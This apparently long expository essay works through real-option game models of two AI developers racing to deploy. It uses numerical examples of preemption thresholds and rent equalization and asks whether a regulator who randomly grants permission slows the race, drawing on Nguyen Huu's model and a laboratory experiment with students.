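# Does unpredictable regulation stop frontier AI developers from rushing? Real-option models of two rivals and a random regulator

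## The race to deploy first, and what a regulator could make unpredictable

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an irreversible investment later. A mining company with an unused licence has one, as does a firm with a finished product it hasn't released. Real-option theory estimates what the freedom to wait is worth. When two firms hold the same option and the first to use it gains an advantage, the value of waiting also depends on what the other firm does, so the analysis requires game theory. Nguyen Huu (2018), in *Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation*, adds a regulator whose decision neither firm can predict. Such a regulator might matter wherever rivals are tempted to release a hazardous technology too soon. In 2026 the obvious candidate is frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, which only a handful of companies know how to build.

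### Why waiting has a value, and how a rival removes it

In an invented example, deploying a product costs a firm 100, which it can never get back. The market for the product is worth 120 today and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 60 in a year. A firm that deploys today gains 120 − 100 = 20. A firm that waits will deploy only if the market has risen, so it gains 80 half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages 40, or about 36 in today's money at an interest rate of 10%. Waiting is better because the firm avoids spending 100 on a product worth 60 if the market falls. If a firm that deployed early could reverse its decision and recover the 100, waiting would have no advantage.

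Waiting does not win at every price. Write V for today's market value. Deploying now and waiting a year are worth the same when

V − 100 = ½ × (1.5V − 100) / 1.1,

which gives V of about 171. Above that level the firm should deploy at once. The level of market value at which a firm stops waiting and deploys is its deployment threshold, and here it stands far above the cost of 100.

If the firm has a rival, the rival might deploy during the year the firm spends waiting and take the whole market. The right-hand side of the equation then shrinks in proportion to the chance that this happens, which lowers the threshold.

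| Chance that the rival deploys during the year | Deployment threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 171 |
| 25% | 135 |
| 50% | 117 |
| 75% | 107 |
| 100% | 100 |

A one-in-four chance of losing the market halves the margin that the lone firm required. When the loss is certain, the option to wait is worth nothing, and the firm deploys as soon as the market covers its cost. Tan (2025) applies real options to the AI race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and makes the same point in general terms, that the value of waiting rises with the harm a mistake would do and that the prospect of coming second reduces it.

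The table takes the rival's behaviour as given, but the rival is making the same calculation. If one firm lowers its threshold, the other is more likely to come second and has reason to lower its own. Both thresholds fall until being first is worth no more than being second. If second place is worth nothing, that happens at 100. If the second firm can still expect 10, from a later and smaller share of the market, it happens at 110, because deploying first then gains 110 − 100, the same 10 that the second firm expects. Below 110 each firm would rather let the other go first, but just above it each wants to deploy slightly before the other. The lowest level at which being first is as good as being second is called the preemption threshold, where preemption means deploying early so that a rival does not deploy first.

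Economists call the firm that deploys first the leader, and the firm that deploys later or never the follower. In the market-entry example of *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014), the leader has a monopoly until the follower decides that the market has grown enough for two. Full models of this kind let the market's value move continuously and let the follower choose when to enter, so they require more than the one line of algebra used for the figures above. They also show that rivalry need not end in a rush. Tan recounts an earlier result by the economist Helen Weeds that, with enough volatility and technical risk, both rivals may hold back, like marathon runners who pace one another and delay the sprint.

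### Too early by whose standard?

A firm is rushing if it deploys at a lower threshold than some benchmark. One possible benchmark is the threshold the same firm would choose if it had no rivals. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) uses this comparison and finds that the threat of a rival investing first can make a firm invest much earlier. In the invented figures, the threshold without rivals is 171, so a firm that deploys at 117 is rushing by this measure.

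The other candidate is society's threshold, which can be higher or lower than the lone firm's. If deployment also does 30 worth of harm to outsiders, the full cost is 130 and the same calculation puts society's threshold at about 223, so even the lone firm, at 171, deploys too soon. If the product instead does no harm and gives its users 30 worth of benefit that the firm cannot charge for, society's threshold drops to 120. The lone firm is then too slow, and a rival that pushed its threshold down to 120 would benefit society. For AI, Tan compares competing developers with society and finds that they always deploy too early, partly because each developer ignores its rival's loss from a catastrophe, even if it counts its own in full.

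A regulator who slows two firms down therefore does good only if they were rushing by society's benchmark. Whether the regulator slows them at all is a separate question, and people can answer it without agreeing on how much harm AI might do.

### Four things a regulator could make unpredictable

"Unpredictable regulation" covers at least four different arrangements, and the word hides how little they have in common.

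A regulator can be unpredictable about who may proceed. This idea entered real-option games as a way to break ties. The economist Steven Grenadier needed to decide which of two property developers would lead if both wanted to build at once, and used a fair coin toss. In a footnote quoted by Nguyen Huu, Grenadier justified this by noting that building requires approval from the local government, and that approval "may depend on who is first in line or arbitrary considerations". Later authors also used a coin toss. Nguyen Huu replaced it with an explicit regulator who, when both firms apply together, admits one, the other or both, with probabilities that the firms know. Under this system of random permission, the firms cannot foresee the regulator's choice, but they know it will come when they apply.

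With random timing, by contrast, firms may know exactly what the rule will require but not when it will arrive. The usual way to describe such an event is by its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year, the chance that no rule has arrived is about 61% after one year and 37% after two, and the average wait is two years. Firms that have already waited two years still face an average wait of two more. A hazard rate can also change with circumstances, and models of AI disasters often let it rise as the technology advances.

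Inspections can also be unpredictable. With surprise audits, for example, a firm may know the rule, the date it takes effect and the penalty, but not whether an inspector will ever open its files. Finally, the severity of the consequence may be uncertain. The firm expects to be caught but doesn't know whether it will get a warning or a ban. The effect of this uncertainty depends on the firm's attitude to risk. A certain fine of 20 and a coin toss between no fine and a fine of 40 have the same average, so a risk-neutral firm treats them alike. A risk-averse firm, which prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average, fears the coin toss more, and a risk-seeking firm fears it less.

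These arrangements can push firms in opposite directions. A regulator slows a firm near its threshold only by making deployment less attractive relative to waiting. Unforeseeable costs on products already in use tend to do this, whereas unforeseeable obstacles that apply only to unreleased products tend to make waiting less attractive and so encourage the firm to deploy sooner. The effect therefore depends heavily on details that the word "unpredictable" leaves out, such as grandfathering, the practice of exempting whatever was deployed before a rule took effect.

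Strictness is also easy to mistake for unpredictability. A regulator who inspects one release in ten at random is both stricter and less predictable than one who never inspects. If firms then slow down, they may be responding only to the inspections and not to their randomness. The fair comparison is with a predictable regulator who is equally strict on average. Such a regulator might announce in advance which tenth of releases it will inspect, or introduce a rule on a fixed date, with a wait equal to the average wait under the random regulator.

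### Why people describe frontier AI as a race of this kind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) traces the analogy between AI and older technologies to classic models of patent races and preemption, in which competition leads firms to move early to secure an advantage. A further worry with AI is that the same pressure leads firms to accept more danger.

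The developers have said similar things about themselves. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to do the same. "I think so," he replied, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, adding that a pause would need international collaboration. In a separate session with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good but would require coordination, and Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin*, an economic model of two firms whose progress raises the risk of disaster, with remarks from these sessions. They conclude that either company would gladly slow down if its competitors did too.

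That conclusion is reasonable, but the remarks support it less clearly than the quotation suggests. Fudenberg and Koh present the two events as one conversation. They also quote Amodei on the difficulty of "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". In the World Economic Forum's transcript from Davos, "they" are geopolitical adversaries, China above all. Amodei said he was "very confident that we can work out" a solution to the competition between himself and Hassabis. The transcript, which is machine-made, also attributes the line "I would prefer that" to Hassabis, while Fudenberg and Koh attribute it to Amodei. And as Nonzero observes, an executive gives up little by endorsing a pause on a condition that nobody expects to be met.

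Later statements describe the pressure between companies more plainly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement among developers that a slowdown might be needed, but that no single developer could risk starting it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and xAI sided with Amodei. Such endorsements are not binding, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written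 later that month, still list as an obstacle that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

Axios and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* both call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. It may not be one. In Fudenberg and Koh's July model, firms behave this way when the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from going further. When the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if its rival stops, and the difficulty is one of trust and timing. The Davos remarks fit either case, because in both a joint pause beats a joint race. To tell the cases apart, we would need to know what Hassabis or Amodei would do on learning that the other had already stopped, which nobody asked them.

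### The exact question

Does a regulator's unpredictability raise the threshold at which the first firm deploys?

The threshold is a level of market value. Raising it delays deployment on average, but the length of the delay depends on how fast the market is growing. Raising the threshold from 117 to 135 delays deployment by nearly three years if the market grows steadily by 5% a year, and by about ten weeks if it doubles every year. For a technology gaining value as quickly as AI, a regulator would have to raise the threshold a lot to delay deployment by much.

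An unpredictable regulator may have two other effects that are easy to confuse with a higher threshold. It may change which firm leads, as a biased coin would, and it may change how often both firms deploy at once. In the model of Nguyen Huu, deploying together pays each firm less than either leading or following, as long as the market is too small for a follower to want to enter. A regulator who never admits two applicants together prevents this outcome. Both effects can be worth a great deal to the firms, but neither necessarily delays deployment. If two firms still apply as soon as the market reaches 110, the technology arrives at 110, whichever firm wins the draw.

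## Calculate how early two rivals deploy without a regulator

The invented example assumed that second place was worth 10. A fuller model has to calculate that value, because it depends on when the second firm chooses to enter, and the first firm's prospects depend on the same choice. With Nguyen Huu's numbers, two rivals deploy when the market reaches only 57% of the level at which a firm without rivals would deploy. Rushing here means deploying earlier than that lone firm would. The model leaves out users' benefits and harm to outsiders, so it can't determine when deployment would be best for society.

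Economists developed this model over nearly thirty years. In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modeled two firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. The firms know exactly how the market will develop, and each adopts early only because the other might. Frank Smets, in a doctoral thesis on foreign investment, made demand random, which gave the firms a valuable option to wait. Grenadier applied the idea to property developers in 1996. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, applied it to research laboratories competing for a patent, where a firm that has invested still doesn't know when it will make the discovery. Grasselli, Leclere and Ludkovski (2013), in *Priority option*, made the two-firm model rigorous and asked how much a firm would pay in advance for the right to go first. Nguyen Huu added the regulator to their model, so removing the regulator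 leaves the standard race.

### The market, the cost and the price of waiting

Let Y be the yearly profit that the market offers to a firm that has it alone. Y follows a geometric Brownian motion, the usual model of a share price, in which percentage changes are random and past changes don't help to predict future ones:

dY = Y (ν dt + η dW)

Here ν is average growth, η is volatility and dW is a random shock with a mean of zero. Nguyen Huu sets ν at 0.01 and η at 0.2, so the market grows by 1% a year on average and often ends a year some 20% above or below that path. A firm alone in the market earns D1 × Y, with D1 = 1. When both firms are in the market, each earns D2 × Y, with D2 = 0.35, so together they earn 70% of what one firm would earn alone. Deployment costs each firm K = 10, which it pays once and never recovers.

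To value a stream of profits, the firm discounts it at the interest rate r of 0.03, allows for growth, and adds a charge for risk. Nguyen Huu takes the charge from a traded asset that moves with the market. The asset returns 4% a year with a volatility of 30%, so investors earn (0.04 − 0.03) / 0.3 = 0.033 for each unit of volatility they bear. At a volatility of 0.2 that comes to 0.0067, and the discount rate net of growth is

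δ = 0.03 − 0.01 + 0.0067 ≈ 0.0267.

A profit stream that starts at Y is worth Y/δ, or 37.5 times Y, so any threshold in Y can also be stated as a market value. A firm that could keep the market to itself forever would break even at Y = 10 / 37.5, or about 0.27.

The model also needs a price for waiting. A promise to pay 1 on the day the market first reaches some higher level x is worth (Y/x)^β today, where β is the positive solution of

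½ η² β (β − 1) + (r − δ) β − r = 0.

With these parameters, β is about 1.71. A promise to pay 1 once the market has doubled is worth 0.31 today, because the market may take a long time to double or may never do so. More volatility lowers β and makes the promise more valuable, since a volatile market is more likely to reach a distant level soon.

### Start with the firm that comes second

The leader cannot value its lead without knowing how long it will last, so the calculation begins with the follower. Its rival is already in the market and nobody else can enter, so the follower can wait as long as it likes. If it plans to enter when the market reaches x, the plan is worth

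(D2 × x/δ − K) × (Y/x)^β.

If the follower waits for a higher x, it makes more profit when it enters, but it enters later, so that profit is discounted more. The two effects balance when D2 × x/δ = K × β/(β − 1) = 24.1, so the follower waits until its share of the market is worth about 2.4 times the cost of entering. Solving for x gives the follower's threshold, Y_F = 1.83.

A firm without rivals faces the same problem with D1 in place of D2, and its threshold is 0.64. The follower needs a market almost three times as large because it gets only 0.35 of the profit. Until it enters, its position is worth

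F = K/(β − 1) × (Y/Y_F)^β = 14.1 × (Y/1.83)^1.71.

The leader's value has three parts:

L = D1 × Y/δ − K − (D1 − D2) × Y_F/δ × (Y/Y_F)^β = 37.5Y − 10 − 44.7 × (Y/1.83)^1.71.

The first term is the value of holding the market forever, the second is the cost, and the third is what the leader will lose when the follower arrives. Nguyen Huu's formula for L omits the cost K below the follower's threshold. This must be a slip, because without K leading would beat following however small the market, and the formula would not produce the thresholds given in the same paper.

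If both firms deploy together, they share the market from the first day and each receives S = D2 × Y/δ − K = 13.1Y − 10. The formulas give these values at several sizes of market:

| Market level Y | Leader, L | Follower, F | Both together, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −6.1 |
| 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −5.2 |
| 0.50 | 3.9 | 1.5 | −3.4 |
| 0.64 | 6.6 | 2.3 | −1.6 |
| 1.00 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
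| 1.83 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At 0.30 a leader would lose money even though the market has passed the break-even point of 0.27, because it won't keep the market for ever. At 1.83 the follower enters immediately, so all three positions are worth the same.

### Why the race ends at 0.37

A lone firm would deploy at 0.64. With two rivals, leading at that point is worth 6.6 and following only 2.3, so each tries to deploy before the other, as in the invented example. They stop at the preemption threshold, Y_L = 0.37, where leading and following are both worth 0.9. Nguyen Huu reports the same value for Y_L.

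Fudenberg and Tirole called the result rent equalization. The competition to be first uses up the whole advantage of being first, so the winner of the race ends up no better off than the loser. The leader still covers its costs, spending 10 on a position worth 10.9 after allowing for the follower's later entry, but it gives up the value of waiting. Since a second deployment would lower total profit, the two rivals would do best together by deploying one product at 0.64 and splitting the proceeds. When the market stands at 0.37, a lone firm's option to deploy later is worth 5.4, while the two rivals' positions are worth 1.8 between them, so racing loses two thirds of the value they could have shared.

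The formula for L shows that a firm deploys early because a rival might take the lead, not because a rival will later share its market. Suppose one firm has a guaranteed right to lead and the other may not enter before it. The designated leader still expects to lose profit once the market reaches 1.83, but the present value of that loss is the same whether it deploys at 0.37 or at 0.64. It therefore waits until 0.64, exactly like a firm with no rival. The "priority option" of Grasselli and colleagues is the value of this guaranteed right to lead. In the running example, when the market stands at 0.37, the designated leader's position is worth about 2.5 and a contestant's 0.9, so a firm should be willing to pay up to 1.6 for the right, a sixth of the cost of deployment.

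The gap between 0.37 and 0.64 can also determine whether deployment happens at all. The market grows by 1% a year on average, but a few very successful paths pull that average up, and the typical path declines by about 1% a year. For a process of this kind, the chance of ever rising from Y to x is (Y/x)^(1 − 2ν/η²), which here is the square root of Y/x. A market at 0.37 has about a 76% chance of ever reaching 0.64, so in roughly one case in four the race produces a deployment that a lone firm would never have made. The same formula gives a 45% chance that the market ever reaches 1.83, so the leader is slightly more likely than not to remain alone.

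None of these numbers describes a real industry, and the preemption threshold depends on them. It depends most on the value of entering second. If the follower could never enter, the threshold would fall to the break-even point of 0.27. If each of two firms could earn half of the lone firm's profit, rather than 0.35 of it, the threshold would rise to 0.41. Raising volatility from 0.2 to 0.3, with δ unchanged, lifts the lone firm's threshold from 0.64 to 0.93 and the preemption threshold from 0.37 to 0.49. Market uncertainty therefore delays even racing firms, though it delays a lone firm much more in absolute terms.

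### When both firms want to go at once

If the market starts below the preemption threshold and climbs gradually, one firm deploys at 0.37 and the other waits until 1.83. Each is equally likely to lead. A market can also open above the threshold, for example because a technical obstacle suddenly disappears. Suppose it opens at 0.5. Leading is then worth 3.9 and following 1.5, but if both firms deploy at once, each loses 3.4. Each firm therefore wants to lead, but would rather wait than deploy at the same time as its rival.

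In a game played in rounds, each firm could act with some probability and, if neither did, try again in the next round. Continuous time has no next round, because there is always another moment between any two. Weeds notes that simply making the rounds ever shorter loses information about what the firms do at the critical instant. Fudenberg and Tirole solved this by stopping the clock. While the date and the market level stay fixed, the firms play repeated rounds, each acting with probability p in every round, until at least one has acted and the clock restarts.

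The value of p follows from the condition that a firm must be indifferent between acting and standing back, since otherwise it would not leave the choice to chance. A firm that stands back in every round eventually sees its rival act, and so it receives F. A firm that acts receives S if the rival acts in the same round and L if it doesn't. Hence

pS + (1 − p)L = F, which gives p = (L − F)/(L − S).

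At 0.5 this is 2.39/7.35, or 0.32. In any one round, both firms act with probability 0.32², about 11%. Exactly one acts in 44% of rounds, and neither does in 46%, in which case they play again. Among the rounds that end the game, both have acted in 11 out of 54, or about 19%. The general formula for that chance is p/(2 − p). In the remaining cases each firm is equally likely to lead, so each has about a 40% chance of leading, a 40% chance of following and a 19% chance of a costly collision. Its average payoff is

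0.40 × 3.9 + 0.40 × 1.5 − 0.19 × 3.4 ≈ 1.5,

which is the follower's value again. Rent equalization survives above the preemption threshold, but by a different route. There the advantage of leading doesn't shrink to nothing. The risk of a collision cancels it.

The risk of simultaneous deployment grows with the market. It is zero at a market size of 0.37, because a firm that gains nothing by leading has no reason to risk a collision. It rises to 35% at 0.64 and 64% at 1.00, although at 1.00 a collision no longer loses money. Simultaneous deployment can therefore be expensive when a market opens suddenly, but it does not affect the threshold at which the first firm deploys in a market that grows gradually.

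The 19% depends on both firms choosing at random. The same game has two other equilibria, in which one firm acts for certain, the other holds back, and they never collide. Nguyen Huu prefers the random equilibrium because it treats identical firms identically and survives small mistakes by either player. Two firms used to deferring to one another might well behave differently. Still, ruling out collisions by assumption isn't satisfactory. Frank Riedel and Jan-Henrik Steg, in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, call tie-breaking by coin toss an ad hoc modification and regard the risk of investing at the same moment as one of the key features of such races. They also give the stopped clock a firmer basis by extending it to random markets and linking its outcomes to the limit of games with ever shorter rounds.

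### Rivals who wait instead

Two firms might agree to wait and deploy together. In the running example, the best market level for deploying together is 1.83, and below that level the agreement would be worth F to each firm. But L exceeds F from 0.37 to 1.83, so either firm would gain by breaking the agreement as soon as the market passed 0.37. The agreement fails because the firm that deploys first can expect to be alone in the market for a long time.

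Weeds found that a patent race can remove that reward. Once one laboratory starts research, it may make the discovery at any moment, and the patent would leave its rival with nothing, so the rival soon starts too. Moving first therefore gives a laboratory only a short lead and starts the race earlier than either would prefer. For some parameter values, a laboratory does better by waiting, and both then start together at a higher threshold than a single laboratory would choose. They even wait longer than they would if they cooperated fully, because two cooperating laboratories would start one after the other.

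This result, which is behind the comparison with long-distance runners, requires the rivals to have a good deal of confidence in each other. When joint waiting is possible, Weeds finds a range of common starting levels that the firms could sustain and concentrates on the one that suits both best, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that two rivals will settle on it.

The race can also disappear when the second firm pays less to enter. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, modify Grenadier's model by lowering the follower's entry cost, since the follower can copy what worked for the leader and avoid what didn't. One of their examples is the ulcer drug Zantac, which succeeded as a second entrant. The outcome depends on β and on the ratio of the leader's cost to the follower's. In their numerical illustration, β is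 1.70, almost the same as in the running example, and the follower takes half the market.

- If the leader's cost is at most equal to the follower's, the ordinary race takes place.
- If it is up to 1.3 times the follower's, firms still race at moderate market levels but would rather follow at high ones.
- Above 1.3 times, neither firm wants to lead at any level.
- Above 1.49 times, neither moves until the market has reached twice the lone firm's threshold, and the follower then enters immediately after the leader.

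Between 1.3 and 1.49, firms may enter a moderate market, hold back in a somewhat larger one, and become willing to enter again in one that is larger still. In a moderate market, the follower would not enter at once, so the leader would have some time alone. In a somewhat larger market, that time is too short to compensate for the higher cost, and profits are not yet large enough to do so.

Even when the market is large enough for entry, neither firm has to enter immediately. Each enters at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between entering and waiting. A firm that waits a year forgoes that year's profit, less the interest on the money it hasn't yet spent. If its rival enters first, it saves the difference between the leader's entry cost and the follower's. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with costs of 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower. At the market level where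 entry first becomes possible, the net profit forgone is about 0.007 a year and the possible saving is 0.3, so each firm enters at a rate of about 2.3% a year. If the market stayed at that level, the average wait for the first firm to enter would be 22 years.

How much the follower must save before the race ends depends on how much profit it can expect. In an earlier version of their paper, *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022) assumed that the follower pays at most half of what the leader pays, and found only delay. The later version shows that a smaller saving is enough. In the running example, where the follower earns only 0.35 of the lone firm's profit, its cost would have to fall from 10 to about 6 before neither firm wanted to lead. A smaller saving would still weaken the race, but the effect can be slight. A saving of a fifth would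 raise the preemption threshold only from 0.37 to 0.41.

A third complication is the number of firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) show in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* that intuition from two-firm models may fail with more firms, because intense competition among the later investors can lead several of them to invest at the same time. The two-firm thresholds are therefore an uncertain guide to an industry with four or five firms.

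### Students in a preemption race

Field data rarely show what a firm would have done without its rivals, but a laboratory experiment can test investors with and without rivals. In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) compared people investing alone with people investing against two competitors. Their 2008 working paper of the same title describes the design in detail.

The participants were 72 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In each round a student received a private cost, drawn at random between 50 and 80, and watched the value of an investment change on a screen. The value started at 50 and rose or fell by 3% every fifth of a second, with a slight upward tendency. The opportunity could also vanish without warning at any step. A student who invested before that happened earned the current value minus the cost. The students played ten rounds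 alone, then 25 rounds in randomly formed groups of three, which made 600 three-firm markets, and then ten more rounds alone. In a group only the first investor earned anything, and nobody learned what the others had done until the round was over. The average student earned $19.56.

The students were split into two equal groups. A lone investor should wait until the value is about 1.5 times the cost under the first group's conditions, and about 1.8 times under the second's. When students invested alone, the median value at which they did so was about 80 in the first group and 87 in the second. With two rivals, it was 66 or 67 in both groups. These estimates allow for rounds in which the opportunity vanished before a student acted. Competition lowered the median value at which students invested by 13 to 20 points, where costs averaged 65. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the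 races, and the one with the highest cost won fewer than 5%.

The experiment supports the central prediction that rivalry brings investment forward. It probably understates the effect on a firm that values its options correctly, because the students invested too early even without a rival. At an average cost of 65, they should have waited for a project value of roughly 98 or 117. The theory was less accurate on the details. It predicted that students with higher costs would accept smaller margins, but most seem to have added roughly the same amount to their cost, a simple rule that reduced their earnings by less than a cent a round.

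The change in conditions made a clear difference to students playing alone but no significant difference once they had rivals. Theory predicts this in a race where losers get nothing, but the result should not be applied to the running example, where the follower keeps an option to enter later. Higher volatility makes that option more valuable and raises the preemption threshold. A test in which second place was worth something would have been closer to Nguyen Huu's model, and the students might have rushed less.

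The students invested earlier as they gained experience. In the first competitive rounds they invested at seven or eight points above cost, almost exactly the best margin for players who all use such a simple rule. The margin then shrank by about a tenth of a point per round under one set of conditions and a fifth of a point under the other, so by the end they were investing earlier than was best for such players.

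## Add a regulator who picks at random which firm may proceed

Suppose the two firms in the running example now need a regulator's permission to deploy, and neither can predict the regulator's decision. In Nguyen Huu's model, this changes little. If the market grows gradually, the first firm still deploys at 0.37, well below the 0.64 at which a firm without rivals would deploy, so by that benchmark the firms rush as much as before. The regulator can influence which firm leads and how often both enter together, but only if the market opens above 0.37.

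In *The Strategic Exercise of Options*, Grenadier (1996) wanted to explain why property developers build in bursts, sometimes even while demand is falling. The random regulator grew out of the paper's footnote on planning approval, which mentions two ways an authority might decide. Approving whoever is first in line rewards haste, while following arbitrary considerations does not necessarily do so.

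Nguyen Huu starts from the idea that a regulator may choose between firms on arbitrary considerations. For example, two firms might answer a call for tenders at nearly the same time, and an authority might compare them on safety, environmental impact or even appearance. If there are enough criteria, the firms can't predict the result, so Nguyen Huu treats it as random. The model is deliberately naive. Its regulator has no aims and no view of what the technology might do, and it decides by fixed odds.

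### Refusals that cost nothing

The regulator accepts neither firm with probability q0, only firm one with probability q1, only firm two with probability q2, and both with probability qS. The firms know these probabilities and cannot change them.

A firm that applies alone fails if the answer is "neither" or "only the other firm". But failure costs it nothing, because it can apply again at once. Nguyen Huu stops the clock while this goes on, just as Fudenberg and Tirole stopped it for the firms' repeated rounds. If the regulator rejects nine applications out of ten, a persistent firm needs ten attempts on average, and all ten take place on the same date, at the same market level and free of charge. If E is what a firm expects to receive once the regulator accepts somebody, then its value before the regulator answers is

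E × (1 − q0) × (1 + q0 + q0² + …) = E.

The chance of a blanket refusal, q0, therefore doesn't affect the result as long as it is below one, so Nguyen Huu sets it to zero. A lone applicant always gets approval eventually. The regulator has to choose between the firms only when both apply at the same moment.

This explains most of the result. Below 0.37, following is worth more than leading, so neither firm applies. At 0.37, one firm applies and the other does not, so the regulator has nothing to decide. The regulator could still matter at that point if its presence led both firms to apply together or deterred both from applying. To rule this out, Nguyen Huu has to solve the game the firms play when both want to lead.

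### What happens when both firms want to lead

In each round, a firm either applies or stands back. The table gives firm one's payoff first and firm two's second.

| | Firm two applies | Firm two stands back |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm one applies** | S1, S2 | L, F |
| **Firm one stands back** | F, L | Play again |

L and F are the values of leading and following, as before. If both apply, the regulator decides, and the firms can expect

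S1 = q1 × L + q2 × F + qS × S,
S2 = q2 × L + q1 × F + qS × S,

where S is the value of deploying together. Nguyen Huu's illustration has q1 = 0.5, q2 = 0.2 and qS = 0.3, so the regulator favours firm one.

In a market that opens at 0.5, leading is worth 3.91, following 1.52 and deploying together −3.44. With this regulator, a simultaneous application is worth 1.23 to firm one and 0.51 to firm two. Both values are still below the 1.52 from following, so each firm would rather follow than apply at the same time as its rival.

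As in the game without a regulator, each firm applies with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between applying and standing back. Firm one is indifferent when firm two's probability, p2, satisfies

p2 × S1 + (1 − p2) × L = F,

which gives p2 = (3.91 − 1.52)/(3.91 − 1.23), or about 0.89. The same calculation for firm two gives p1 = (3.91 − 1.52)/(3.91 − 0.51), or about 0.70. Without a regulator, both probabilities were 0.32. The firms apply more often because the regulator has made a tie less dangerous, and the firm that the regulator disfavours applies more often than the favourite. Firm one has less to fear from a tie, so only a very determined rival can make it hesitate.

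This exactly cancels the regulator's bias. In rounds with at least one applicant, both firms apply 65% of the time, firm one applies alone 8% of the time and firm two applies alone 27% of the time. The regulator splits the 65% into 32% in which firm one leads, 13% in which firm two leads and 19% in which both enter. Adding the rounds with a single applicant, firm one leads 8 + 32 = 40% of the time, firm two leads 27 + 13 = 40% of the time, and they enter together in the remaining 19%, the same figures as in a market without a regulator.

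The match is no accident of the numbers. Write x1 and x2 for the final chances that each firm leads, and xS for the chance that both enter. Indifference means that each firm's average payoff is F, so for firm one

x1 × L + x2 × F + xS × S = F.

Since the three chances add up to one, this simplifies to x1 × (L − F) = xS × (F − S). Firm two's condition is the same with x2 in place of x1, so the two must be equal. The regulator's probabilities appear nowhere in these conditions, which means that any bias small enough for both firms to remain indifferent leaves the outcome unchanged. (Nguyen Huu's printed formula assigns these chances to the firms' applications. They are the chances after the regulator has decided, as the paper's own discussion makes clear.)

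The same reasoning applies at the threshold of 0.37. As the market level approaches it from above, the advantage of leading shrinks to zero, and so does each firm's probability of applying in any one round. In the limit, the firms never apply simultaneously, and each leads half the time. At the threshold, the regulator neither encourages the firms to apply simultaneously nor deters them from applying.

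### Where the bias starts to count

A tie is more attractive in larger markets, because firms earn more by leading and lose less by deploying together. At a market level of 0.53, which Nguyen Huu calls Y1, firm one does as well in a tie as it does by following. For firm two, which has worse odds, that level is Y2 = 0.72. These two thresholds determine what the firms do in a market that opens above 0.37.

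- Between 0.37 and 0.53, both firms apply at random and the bias cancels out.
- Between 0.53 and 0.72, firm one always applies. Firm two would rather follow than risk a tie, so it stands back until the market reaches 1.83.
- Between 0.72 and 1.83, both apply immediately and the regulator's odds decide the outcome. If only one gets in, the other follows at 1.83.
- Above 1.83, both enter, because even a firm that loses the draw wants to follow at once.

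The next table applies the formulas to three opening levels, with and without Nguyen Huu's regulator.

| Market opens at | Regulator | Firm one leads | Firm two leads | Both enter | Value to firm one | Value to firm two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | None | 40% | 40% | 19% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | Random | 40% | 40% | 19% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.60 | None | 34% | 34% | 31% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.60 | Random | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.9 | 2.1 |
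| 1.00 | None | 18% | 18% | 64% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.00 | Random | 50% | 20% | 30% | 7.8 | 5.8 |

In all six cases at least one firm deploys immediately, so the regulator can delay only the second deployment. At 1.00 it admits both firms together less than half as often as they would have entered together without it, which could matter if two deployments are more hazardous than one. Neither firm loses from having this regulator, and in the larger market both gain, because it prevents some of the simultaneous entries that would have used up their profits.

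The change at 0.53 is abrupt. Just below that level, firm two applies in nearly every round and leads 38% of the time, but at 0.53 it stops applying altogether. Although the market has hardly changed, firm one no longer minds a tie, so firm two can't discourage firm one by applying.

### Coin tosses and favourites

With a fair coin, q1 and q2 are both one half and qS is zero. The regulator never admits both firms, so a tie is worth the average of L and F. A tie is therefore better than following whenever leading is, so both firms apply as soon as the market passes 0.37. In a market that opens at 0.5, the coin raises each firm's value from 1.5 to 2.7 by removing the risk of a collision. Earlier authors who broke ties with a coin toss thus got the threshold right, but in markets that open above it, they gave firms a higher payoff than firms would get without a coin.

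A biased coin produces the same behaviour. If firm two wins only one toss in ten, a tie at 0.5 is worth 0.1 × 3.91 + 0.9 × 1.52 = 1.76 to it, still more than the 1.52 it would get by following. The same holds for any chance of winning, however small, because a firm that loses the toss still gets the follower's payoff.

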